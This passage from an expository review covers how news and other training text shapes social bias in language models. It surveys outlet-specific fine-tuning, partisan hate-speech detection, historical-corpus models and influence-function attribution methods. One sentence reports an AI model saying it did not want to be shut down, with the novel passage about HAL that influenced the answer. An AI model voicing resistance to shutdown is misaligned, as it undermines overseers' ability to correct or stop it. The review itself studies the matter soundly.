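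The researchers acknowledge that they picked the police example from hundreds of groups. They say they studied only a few interesting examples and warn against drawing firm conclusions about the newspapers without more thorough research. They also don't report comparing copies of the model trained on two different halves of the same outlet's articles. That would show how much the words change by chance. Without it, we can't tell whether "polite" and "loyal" reflect Fox News's coverage in general or a few stories that happened to be in the sample.

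### The same text can produce different pictures

The same articles had very different effects on the five models. Training on *New Yorker* articles lowered the correlation between RoBERTa's old and new profiles of age groups by only 0.08, but lowered it by 0.72 in XLM-R, a model that covers 100 languages. Nearly half of RoBERTa's original training text was news, which may be why a few thousand more articles changed it so little, although BART had the same original training text and its correlation fell by 0.48.

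Before doing any training on news, Choenni and colleagues compared the emotion profiles of several models that come in a base and a large version. The two versions' profiles showed little or no correlation, even though their developers had trained them on the same text and task, and the large version just has more parameters. The highest correlation between any two models was 0.44, for the base versions of RoBERTa and BART.

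The two versions agreed less closely than they would have if the training text alone determined a model's picture of each group. The researchers conclude that other modelling decisions also affect what a model learns about groups. Some of the disagreement may come from the measure, since a few different words at the bottom of a list of 200 can change a group's profile. Even so, the result is a serious problem for predicting a model's stereotypes by reading its training corpus.

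The researchers lacked the resources to train the large versions of the models on the five outlets, so the news experiment doesn't show whether a large RoBERTa would also have become more negative toward the police after training on *New Yorker* articles.

### Media diets and American surveys

Choenni and colleagues had no outside standard for judging the output of a copy trained on Fox News. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) used the outlet's own audience as the standard in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. If a model trained on Fox News articles gives the same answers as people who get their news from Fox, it has probably learned something real about the coverage.

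They took BERT and adapted it to a week of coronavirus articles from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio (NPR), about 384 articles at a time. BERT suited the purpose because its original text was Wikipedia and books, with no online news. They then turned survey questions into sentences with a blank, such as one that described closing most businesses as "[blank]" to address the outbreak. The score for an answer $w$ was

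$$s=\frac{P_{\text{adapted}}(w)}{P_{\text{BERT}}(w)},$$

so a score of 2 means that the week's articles doubled the word's probability. To reduce the effect of exact wording, the researchers added up the probabilities of synonyms, counting "required" and "compulsory" along with "necessary".

The comparison answers came from four Pew Research Center surveys in March, April and June 2020, which asked people for their main source of news. Across all questions and audiences, the correlation between the scores and the share of people who chose each answer was 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.27 for BERT without training on news articles, and 0.24 for a much simpler model that only learned sequences of up to three words. Without the synonyms, the correlation fell to 0.19. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference.

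A correlation of 0.46 is moderate and means that the scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the answers. Even after the researchers added information about each audience, the prediction error was still about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This information covered age, education, race and sex, as well as the share of the audience that followed coronavirus news very closely. None of the demographic measures was a significant predictor, and the media score was significant only in combination with attention. According to the fitted equation, an increase of 1 in the score changes the predicted share by

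$$-0.204+0.523\,a,$$

where $a$ is the share of the audience paying very close attention. The effect is zero when 39 percent do so, and 0.11 when 60 percent do. The pattern makes sense, since people who ignore the news can't take their opinions from it. The demographic controls are weaker than they look, however. With only four audiences, the data contain few combinations of age, education and outlet, so the equation can't separate them well.

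The method did worse on the economy. The researchers compared models trained on economic news with 24 months of consumer confidence surveys, and the overall correlation was only 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the country had been doing, but negative for questions about people's own past finances, which people know about without reading the news.

Chu and colleagues state that they did not measure causation. That is an important limit on their findings about the audience, because people choose outlets that already suit their opinions. But the copies of the model differed only in the articles they were trained on, so the articles caused the differences between their scores, apart from chance in training. Chu and colleagues did not ask about a social group, but they show that a model can pick up an outlet's view of a pandemic from a few hundred articles, which makes it plausible that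 a model could pick up a view of migrants in the same way.

### Partisan news and the detection of hate speech

A model's picture of a group matters most when people use the model to make decisions, such as what counts as hate speech. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied how partisan text affects hate speech detection. They collected six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and Reddit. They removed anything that a program classed as hateful, to test whether the remaining text could still cause unfairness. Then they continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each corpus.

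The models' political scores came from the political compass test, a popular online questionnaire whose 62 statements give a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right, but news had a small effect. It moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points, while Reddit moved it by 1.60. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. More text and more rounds of training did not push the model to the extremes. If models get their facts from newspapers but more of their attitudes from forums, the number of news articles in a corpus will be a poor guide to a model's politics.

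Next, the researchers trained the original RoBERTa model and four of the partisan ones to recognise hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. Their overall scores were nearly the same. On one dataset, the original model scored 88.7 percent, the left-leaning news model 88.8 and the right-leaning news model 88.5. The scores differed more when the researchers separated the examples by the group under attack. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate speech against Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, while the model trained on right-leaning news was better at recognising it against Christians and men.

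One might conclude that the right-leaning news model overlooked attacks on minorities. The paper's more detailed figures suggest otherwise.

| Group under attack | Hate speech caught, left-leaning news (percent) | Hate speech caught, right-leaning news (percent) | Correct alarms, left-leaning news (percent) | Correct alarms, right-leaning news (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 84.7 | 85.3 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
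| Muslims | 85.1 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 78.5 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Women | 74.5 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 76.8 |
| Christians | 74.1 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Men | 70.9 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 79.0 |

The right-leaning news model caught about as much hate speech against Black people and Muslims as the left-leaning one, but it scored lower for these groups because it raised more false alarms. It did miss slightly more hate speech against Asian people. One possible reason for the false alarms is that right-leaning outlets mention Muslims more often in hostile contexts, so the word itself becomes a sign of hostility, though the study did not test this. A website using the right-leaning model would remove more harmless posts about Muslims, while one using the left-leaning model would leave up more attacks on Christians and men.

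Most of these gaps are between one and eight percentage points, and Feng and colleagues don't give a margin of error for each group. They used the same starting model, labelled examples and all the same settings throughout, so the partisan text is the most likely cause of the larger gaps.

### Novels can have similar effects

Researchers have since used the same design with other kinds of text, including Chinese state news. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) applied it to 593 bestselling novels, grouped by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They trained versions of Llama 3, Mixtral and Gemini on each decade's novels and asked them to complete sentences about people in particular roles, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". In the completions, the share of women in leadership roles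 rose from 8 percent with novels from the 1950s to 22 percent with novels from the 2010s, though it dipped to 4 percent just before the 1990s.

Negative portrayals of Islam increased from 26 to 38 percent with novels from the 2000s, probably because of the attacks of September 2001. This makes it harder to attribute a model's link between Islam and violence to newspapers. The novelists presumably followed the news, but a model could learn the link from their books without being trained on any news reports.

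The models had probably already been trained on many of these novels. Between 59 and 92 percent of the titles in each decade were also in Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that developers have used to train language models. The extra training may therefore have strengthened existing associations rather than created new ones.

### Models that start from nothing

A model given extra training on one outlet's articles is still influenced by its original training text. When RoBERTa describes the police as "polite" after training on Fox News, the description may draw on both the new articles and the web pages used in its earlier training. A model trained from scratch on chosen text has no earlier material to mix in. Fittschen, Li and colleagues, in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, found that models trained from scratch on historical text distinguished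 periods better than existing models given extra training. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) also found that a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the time much better than a present-day model.

Most recent work of this kind uses old text, which is out of copyright and contains nothing from the modern web. The share that comes from newspapers varies widely. StoriesLM, from 2024, is a family of small models trained on historical American newspapers, with cut-off dates from 1900 to 1963. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, for which 97.7 percent of the text comes from books in Harvard's library.

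The largest model in these studies is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. This pair resembles the comparison needed to test the inheritance claim, in which only the corpus differs. So far they have compared the two models on general knowledge, language and arithmetic, but not on how they portray social groups. They warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive text.

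Even a full comparison of the twins couldn't isolate the effect of the press, because their corpora also differ in century, genre, spelling and number of scanning errors. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available modern model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off date. They add that a conversation with a historical model doesn't establish what people of the time believed.

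Modern text can also easily get into training data meant to be historical. Talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936. TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because libraries had catalogued some long-running journals under the year they began. Luo and colleagues point out that later social values could also leak in and would be much harder to spot than a date. Modern influence can enter during post-training too. Talkie's developers used a present-day Claude model to judge its answers, and they concede that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period.

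The best figures on social groups come from work on Polish. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled about 3.1 billion words published between 1800 and 1918, mostly in newspapers and other periodicals, and trained three models on them. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced an antisemitic stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model instead imitated a demographic study and invented the statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 Jews in the whole province three lines later. Both models were trained on the same text, so the difference is consistent with the finding that a model's size can change its stereotypes.

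A prompt like that encourages prejudice, so Kocur also tested the largest model with 2,577 openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 12.4 percent of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these 320 continuations and judged 3 to be prejudiced. Multiplying the two rates gives about 1 prejudiced continuation in 100, but because the sample was so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 in 100. Modern language models could not replace reading by hand, because when five of them judged a similar set of continuations by the same written rules, the highest rate of prejudice they found was 6.3 times the lowest.

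A model trained mostly on periodicals from a deeply antisemitic period writes fluent antisemitism when prompted to, but rarely when the prompt is neutral. Without a matching model trained on Polish books from the same years, we can't say whether the periodicals made the antisemitism worse.

That comparison is now fairly cheap. Kocur's three models cost about $104 to train. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on a small corpus, at low cost, could develop biases similar to BERT's. The *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) also makes old newspapers easier to use by turning them into billions of tokens of training text, with a warning about the racism and sexism in them. A researcher could train one small model on these newspapers and another on Harvard's books from the same decades to compare the two sources while holding the period constant.

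## Can a bias be traced to particular documents?

Training one copy of a model on Fox News and another on the *New Yorker* can show that the two outlets have different effects, but not which articles cause them. The direct way to find out would be to remove one article, train the model again and measure the difference. Testing every article in an archive of a million this way would mean training a million models. Several teams have therefore tried to estimate these differences without retraining.

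### How to estimate one article's effect

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out a method for GloVe embeddings. The quantity they estimate is the differential bias. If $w$ is the embedding trained on the whole corpus, $\tilde w$ is the embedding trained without document $k$, and $B$ is a measure of bias such as the WEAT effect size, then the differential bias of the document is

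$$\Delta_k B = B(w)-B(\tilde w).$$

The value is positive if the document raises the bias and negative if it lowers it. The inheritance claim is based on the same comparison, but here the source is a single document.

The method depends on how GloVe learns. GloVe first makes a weighted count, $X_{ij}$, of how often word $j$ appears near word $i$ (here, within eight words). It then looks for the vectors that minimise

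$$J=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f(X_{ij})\,(w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij})^2.$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $u_j$ is a separate vector for word $j$ as a neighbour. The numbers $b_i$ and $c_j$ are adjustments for each word. The expression in brackets is the gap between the model's prediction and the logarithm of the real count. The weight $f(x)$ is $(x/100)^{0.75}$ for counts up to 100 and 1 above that, so common pairs get more weight.

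The corpus's counts $X$ are the sum of the counts from each document. Removing document $k$ means subtracting its counts $X^{(k)}$, which gives $\tilde X = X-X^{(k)}$.

Working out how the vectors would change is harder. Influence functions, a method from statistics, give an approximate answer. If we think of the loss $J$ as a valley, training moves the vectors to the bottom, where the ground is level. Removing a document changes the valley's shape slightly, so the old position is now on a slope. We can use the steepness of that slope and the curvature of the valley to estimate roughly how far away the new bottom is.

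With millions of parameters, the curvature is a huge table of numbers called the Hessian. For the *New York Times* corpus in this study, it would have about 86 million rows and as many columns. Brunet and colleagues made the problem manageable by treating $u$, $b$ and $c$ as fixed while they estimated the change. Each word's vector then depends only on that word's own counts, and the Hessian splits into a separate block of 200 by 200 numbers for each word. The estimate becomes

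$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-H_i^{-1}\,[\,g_i(\tilde X)-g_i(X)\,],$$

where the slope and the curvature for word $i$ are

$$g_i(X)=\sum_j 2f(X_{ij})(w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij})\,u_j,\qquad H_i=\sum_j 2f(X_{ij})\,u_ju_j^{\top}.$$

A WEAT score depends only on the words in its lists. The main test Brunet and colleagues used has 32 words, so the program has to update at most 32 vectors per article, which is fast enough to cover a whole archive.

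### A small example

In this invented example, each vector has two numbers. "Astronomy" appears near "he" 20 times in the corpus and near "she" 8 times. An interview with a female astronomer accounts for 2 of those 8. To simplify the arithmetic, "he" has the vector (1, 0) and "she" has (0, 1), both as words and as neighbours, and all the adjustments are zero.

1. Training sets the vector for "astronomy" to the logarithms of its counts. These are 3.00 for 20 and 2.08 for 8, so the vector is (3.00, 2.08).
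2. Without the interview, the count for "she" is 6, and its logarithm is 1.79. The second number in the vector is now 0.29 too high.
3. The slope at the old position is $2\times f(6)\times 0.29$, or 0.070.
4. The curvature is $2\times f(8)$, or 0.30.
5. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a shift of 0.23, so the estimated new vector is (3.00, 1.85).

| "Astronomy" (all numbers invented) | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Difference |
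|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the interview | (3.00, 2.08) | 0.821 | 0.570 | 0.251 |
| Without it, estimated | (3.00, 1.85) | 0.851 | 0.525 | 0.326 |
| Without it, after retraining | (3.00, 1.79) | 0.858 | 0.513 | 0.345 |

If this difference were the whole bias measure, the interview's estimated differential bias would be 0.251 − 0.326, or −0.075, meaning that the interview makes "astronomy" less male. Retraining gives −0.094, so the estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, because it uses the curvature from before the removal. The error grows with the size of the removal. If the interview had supplied 4 of the 8 appearances, the estimated shift would have been 0.41 and the true shift 0.69.

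### Twenty years of the New York Times

Brunet and colleagues applied the method to 1,412,846 *New York Times* articles from January 1987 to June 2007. They trained ten embeddings on the same articles, changing only the random numbers used in training. Their main test, a WEAT, compared science words, such as "physics" and "astronomy", with arts words, such as "poetry" and "dance", by how close they are to male and female words. The average effect size was 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across training runs. A positive value means that science is more closely associated with male words than the arts are.

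They then estimated the differential bias of every article. Almost all the estimates were close to zero, and even the most influential article changed the effect size by only 0.006, or about half of one percent. Two embeddings trained on the same text usually differ by much more than that, so nobody could check the estimate for one article by retraining without it.

The researchers therefore removed batches of the 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 articles that raised the bias most, and batches of the same sizes that lowered it most. For each batch, they trained five new embeddings on the remaining articles. They ran similar tests on Simple English Wikipedia, and with a second WEAT that compares musical instruments with weapons.

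The estimates agreed closely with retraining, accounting for at least 98.5 percent of the variation in the retrained effect sizes (an $r^2$ of at least 0.985) in all four combinations of corpus and test. This impressive result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because each correlation covers only ten batches, which were chosen to have very different effects. A high $r^2$ also doesn't rule out errors of scale, and the method underestimated the change when a removal was large enough to reverse the bias. The retraining checked the estimates only for batches, not for single articles.

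Removing articles at random had almost no effect. It changed the bias significantly for only 2 of 36 batches from the two corpora, about what chance would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold. Removing targeted batches changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases.

Removing the 1,000 articles that raised the bias most, just 0.07 percent of the corpus, reversed the effect, so that science became the subject more closely associated with women. The researchers had chosen the articles by their effect on GloVe, but removing the top 10,000, less than 1 percent of the corpus, also reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. The removal had not simply made the embeddings worse overall, since they were still about as good at analogies such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to France".

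A simpler method, based on how removing a document changes a table of word counts, was much worse at finding influential documents. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten articles it picked lowered the effect size by 4 percent, compared with 40 percent for the ten picked by the influence method.

### What the influential articles were about

The researchers published the titles of the 50 most influential *Times* articles. Those that lowered the bias included "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition, and several reports on estrogen research. Many others contained interviews with female doctors or scientists. The articles that raised the bias included several obituaries of male astronomers and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which listed almost only men.

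One of the obituaries was for an astronomer who died at 93, and most astronomers of his generation were men. His obituary could be accurate and respectful and still move "astronomy" closer to "he". The bias in such articles comes from who was able to become an astronomer and whose death the newspaper chose to report, so these articles are better evidence of news selection than of framing.

Some of the results are harder to understand. "The Guide", a list of events on Long Island, raised the bias even though it mentioned an astronomy event run by a group for women in science. Two or three other articles seemed unrelated to the subject. Some influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related words near male or female ones, so a search for sentences that mention both "physics" and "he" would have missed them.

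### Why rare words make the bias easy to reverse

Many of the 50 articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists. Brunet and colleagues found that the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83 percent of the variation in how far the word moved when they removed the influential articles.

In the small example, removing 2 of the 8 appearances of "astronomy" near "she" shifted the word's vector by about 0.29. If there had been 800 appearances, removing 2 would have shifted it by less than 0.003. But WEAT gives every word in a list the same weight, so "astronomy" counts as much as "science". Someone who wants to change the score can therefore do it with the fewest edits by targeting the rare words.

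This makes the reversal less dramatic than it sounds. It is more likely that removing the 1,000 articles moved a few rare words far enough to outweigh the other words in the test than that those articles created the association between science and men while the other 1.4 million were neutral. The drop in word2vec doesn't rule out the rare-word explanation, because the researchers measured it with the same words. It would help to choose the articles with one set of science words and measure the bias with another. If "biology" and "laboratory", which aren't in the test, also became less associated with men, the articles would have had a broad effect on how the embedding represents science.

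The figure of 0.07 percent is also a little misleading, because it is the 1,000 articles' share of all the articles. The relevant share is of the articles that mention astronomy, and it may be much larger.

However, the vector for a rare word does depend on a few documents, so the sensitivity of rare words isn't just a flaw in WEAT. If a newspaper mentions a small ethnic group in only 40 articles, those articles will largely determine how an embedding trained on that newspaper represents the group.

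### From single articles to whole outlets

To compare newspapers, we would want to estimate how much each outlet contributes to a bias, not just each article. Differential bias can be measured for any group of documents removed from the corpus, such as everything by one author. Brunet and colleagues also found that adding up the estimates for individual documents gives nearly the same answer as estimating the effect of removing the whole set. A researcher with a mixed corpus could therefore add up the estimates for each newspaper's articles. But the approximation works only if the removed part is small, so it couldn't reliably estimate the effect of removing all the news.

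McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, seems from the title to do something similar. "Source criticism" is a term from the humanities for judging how reliable a source is. In fact, the method doesn't group documents by author or publisher. It gives each document its own weight, according to its differential bias $\beta^{(k)}$:

$$X' = X-\beta^{(k)}X^{(k)}.$$

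The program subtracts a fraction of a document's counts if the document raises the bias, and adds some if the document lowers it, because $\beta^{(k)}$ is then negative. It never removes a document entirely. McGovern tested this only on Simple English Wikipedia, where the effect size fell from 0.577 to 0.461 for science and arts, and from 1.04 to 0.964 for instruments and weapons.

These improvements are small. The starting points are also puzzling, because Brunet and colleagues measured 0.957 and 0.108 before any changes, using a Wikipedia corpus of the same size and nearly the same settings. The gap between the two papers' starting points is larger than either improvement. McGovern presents the work as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how much of a bias comes from a particular source.

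### Extending the method to neural networks

The GloVe method needs a table of word counts, which a neural network doesn't have. Earlier influence functions for neural networks assumed that researchers would test a model on the same task it was trained for. That assumption fails when a WEAT is used to measure bias in word2vec, which is trained to predict neighbouring words. In *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022) showed mathematically that influence functions can still be used when the two tasks differ. Their formula combines the direction in which a training sentence moves the model with the direction that would change the WEAT score.

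The method was checked against actual retraining only on a small artificial dataset with three clusters of points, leaving out one point at a time. The estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the retraining results for every point in one cluster, but for only 52 and 44 percent of the points in the other two. That is accurate enough to find sentences that may have contributed to a bias, but not to measure a sentence's exact contribution.

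They then applied it to word2vec embeddings trained on sentences that Wikipedia editors had revised to be more neutral. In the neutral versions, two of the sentences that most affected a test of racial bias were definitions of "Islamophobia" and "Jewish self-hatred". Neither contained any of the African American or European American names in the test. The researchers found that the African American names were closer to religious words, and these sentences put religious words near "hatred".

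These embeddings represent only which words appear together, so an article that condemns prejudice can strengthen the association it condemns, even though a reader understands who is being criticised. This could easily happen with news, since reports on hate crimes also put a group's name near words such as "hatred" and "attack".

Sentences can reduce a bias score for equally odd reasons. One sentence about Barack Obama returning from vacation in designer sunglasses lowered the racial bias score because "vacation" is on the list of pleasant words. When Silva and colleagues trained the embeddings further to undo the effects of the harmful sentences and reinforce the helpful ones, most of the bias scores moved close to zero. This confirms that such sentences can change the score, but it doesn't prove that they caused the original bias, because the right extra training could also cancel a bias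 that came from somewhere else.

### Influence in large language models

With a large language model, each prompt and each possible answer is a separate question. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked how much each training passage $z$ had raised the probability of a particular answer. Their estimate is

$$\mathcal I(z)\approx-\nabla f^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

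Here $f$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and $L(z)$ is the model's error in predicting the passage. Each $\nabla$ stands for a slope, $G$ approximates the curvature, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. An influence of 0.1 means adding another copy of the passage to the training text would raise the answer's probability by about 11 percent.

The team used models with up to 52 billion parameters and searched about 10 million passages, a fraction of the training text. Each search returned a list of passages ranked by their influence on the model's answer. The top passages for a smaller model, with 810 million parameters, often just shared a phrase with the answer, while those for the largest model often shared a theme. When an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal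 asks its crew why they have to leave. Another influential passage was about a man close to death in a desert.

Influences above 0.1 were rare, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers they studied came from many passages combined. If the same is true of stereotypes, no single article will explain why a model writes that a teenager died. A useful study would have to add up small influences across thousands of articles and compare the totals for news, fiction and forums.

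Word order also matters, because a passage had a clear influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. The way a journalist structures a report might therefore affect a model. For example, a report that introduces "the teenager" and then describes a stabbing might affect how a model continues "The teenager", while a report that describes the stabbing first and gives the attacker's age at the end might have little effect. The study did not test this.

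Searching the entire training text with this method would cost about as much as pretraining the model, which the team put at millions of dollars. They reduced the cost per question by handling dozens of questions in one search. Retraining the model to check the estimates would also have been too expensive, so they compared the estimates with a mathematical stand-in for retraining, which adjusts the finished model to fit one passage while keeping it close to its current state. They leave open how well this reflects real training. They studied only the pretrained models, although the assistant that gave the answers had received further training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends influence estimates across both pretraining and further training, but its accuracy test used a tiny model and included fewer than two million of its parameters in the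 calculation.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a complete training corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4. Their method, TrackStar, stores a compressed record for each of the 365 million passages, showing the direction in which training on that passage would shift the model's parameters. TrackStar then only has to compare each question with the stored records, though these take up 87 terabytes.

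The team tested TrackStar on facts, such as the city where someone died. They gave the finished model one extra training step on each of the passages that TrackStar ranked highest, and the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points. Passages found by a keyword search raised it by 0.83 points. But the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, placing one in its top ten results for 85 percent of the questions, compared with 52 percent for TrackStar.

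The text that supports an answer often isn't the text that influences the model most. When a model was asked where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model's answer may be a guess based on associations between names and nationalities. Such a guess is very close to a stereotype, and it could come from thousands of ordinary articles that never mention the person.

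Checking a passage's effect with an extra training step takes less computation than retraining, but it shows only what the passage does when the model reads it last. Retraining is a better check, and it is possible for smaller models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how models learn grammar and checked the results by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or almost eight months on a single GPU.

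Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A publisher seeking payment and a developer who doesn't want to pay would have good reasons to prefer different methods.

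### Searching for the model's words in its training text

Text matching takes much less computation. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine for collections with trillions of tokens. The program sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can find or count any phrase without reading the whole corpus. If the corpus is public, a researcher can look up how often "The teenager died" appears and on which pages.

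Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built on this engine to trace the output of the Allen Institute's Olmo models. The system, also called OLMoTrace, works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training text.
2. It keeps the least predictable ones, which tend to be long or contain unusual words.
3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents.
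4. It ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length, even though the training text contains 4.6 trillion tokens. It runs on one ordinary server with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processors. Many of the documents come with a web address, so a user can see whether a phrase appeared in a newspaper, on a blog or in a novel.

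The team warns against treating these documents as causes of the model's answer. A model could have learned "died at the scene" from any of thousands of reports, and OLMoTrace would show at most ten, picked at random. No one has used retraining to test whether the matching documents affect the answer, and Chang and colleagues' results with keyword search suggest that many have little effect.

Changes in wording also make sources harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. In longer snippets, the new names broke up the matches, and the true source no longer ranked first. Rewritten press releases would cause the same problem for news.

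A test on moral judgements shows that exact matching may reveal little about a bias. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on the answers of an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters. Little of the text matched the training data word for word. Of the matching words, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent were in its decision. The decision's share must be small partly because decisions are short. But a biased judgement can be a single word, such as "guilty", and finding that word in the training text would not explain the bias.

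For social bias, counting patterns across a corpus may be more useful than matching a model's output to particular documents. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared how often men and women appeared in different occupations in a sample of an earlier version of Dolma and in text written by the Olmo model trained on it. The two were strongly correlated, though the base model mentioned women less than the corpus did in every occupation. This fits the idea that the model learned these proportions and exaggerated the shortage of women. But the researchers did not test this by removing text, and other features of the corpus could follow the same pattern. They also did not separate news from other text.

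The same bias can also come from training after pretraining. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows an Olmo 3 model through four stages, from the base model to the finished one. In the examples used for the first stage of post-training, most of the 15 occupations studied were mainly associated with men. Searching only the pretraining text could therefore miss part of the source of a chatbot's bias.

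### Reading what a model has learned

Instead of searching for documents, researchers can look inside a model. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small GPT-style model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. For any sentence, only 50 of several thousand features can be active, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to.

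The researchers wrote 665 short prompts and labelled them with 11 concepts, such as marriage, wealth and love. They then checked which features became active for each concept. The clearest feature responded to men. More features responded to women, but these usually responded to something else as well, such as family or marriage. Marriage was strongly linked with wealth and society but only weakly with love, which fits the novels well.

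Some of these links may come from how the prompts were labeled. The prompt "His wife" counted as an example of marriage, women and men, so a feature that detects only the word "wife" would appear to link all three. The results also depend on which concepts the researchers chose. They couldn't have found a link between women and religion, because religion wasn't on the list.

This approach maps the model's associations but doesn't identify the documents that produced them. It takes fairly little computation at this scale, since the training text has only 7.6 million tokens. Mahran and Simbeck did not retrain the model with any of the novels left out. They also had no second model trained on different books, so we can't tell which associations are peculiar to these novelists and which would appear in almost any English text.

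## Can the influence be followed from the press to widely used chatbots?

The developers of ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't remove a newspaper from it and retrain the model. They can still trace the influence in stages, by finding press text in an open corpus, testing whether it changes a small model, and looking for the same change in a commercial one. The two fullest attempts concern politics rather than social groups. One is about how models describe governments, mainly China's, and the other about models' stances on policies such as migration.

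If newspaper text can spread across the web, enter a training corpus and change what a model writes about a parliament, it can presumably also change what a model writes about a social group such as teenagers. The effect may not be as strong, because a government can make many newspapers print the same words about its leader, while nobody coordinates the coverage of teenagers in this way. Post-training probably also matters more for social groups, since developers try hard to stop chatbots from insulting Muslims and have less reason to adjust what chatbots write about China's legislature.

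### State-written news in an open corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues reported six linked studies. They started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

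The researchers looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They calculated the cosine similarity between the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents that each have 100 different five-word sequences, and share 20 of them, would score 0.2. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86 percent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95 percent.

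About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. The share ranged from 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and stayed close to the overall rate among documents about soccer or the weather. A similarly sized collection of Chinese Wikipedia articles matched only 0.13 percent of the corpus.

Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.6 percent of all the Chinese documents. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's and a fiction site's. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and many combined unrelated content. The researchers think the true share is probably higher than 12.2 percent, because they may have missed some government and news sites, though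 their search of web addresses could also have wrongly included others. Even so, counting only pages from newspapers' web addresses could miss most of the text in a corpus that resembles what the newspapers printed.

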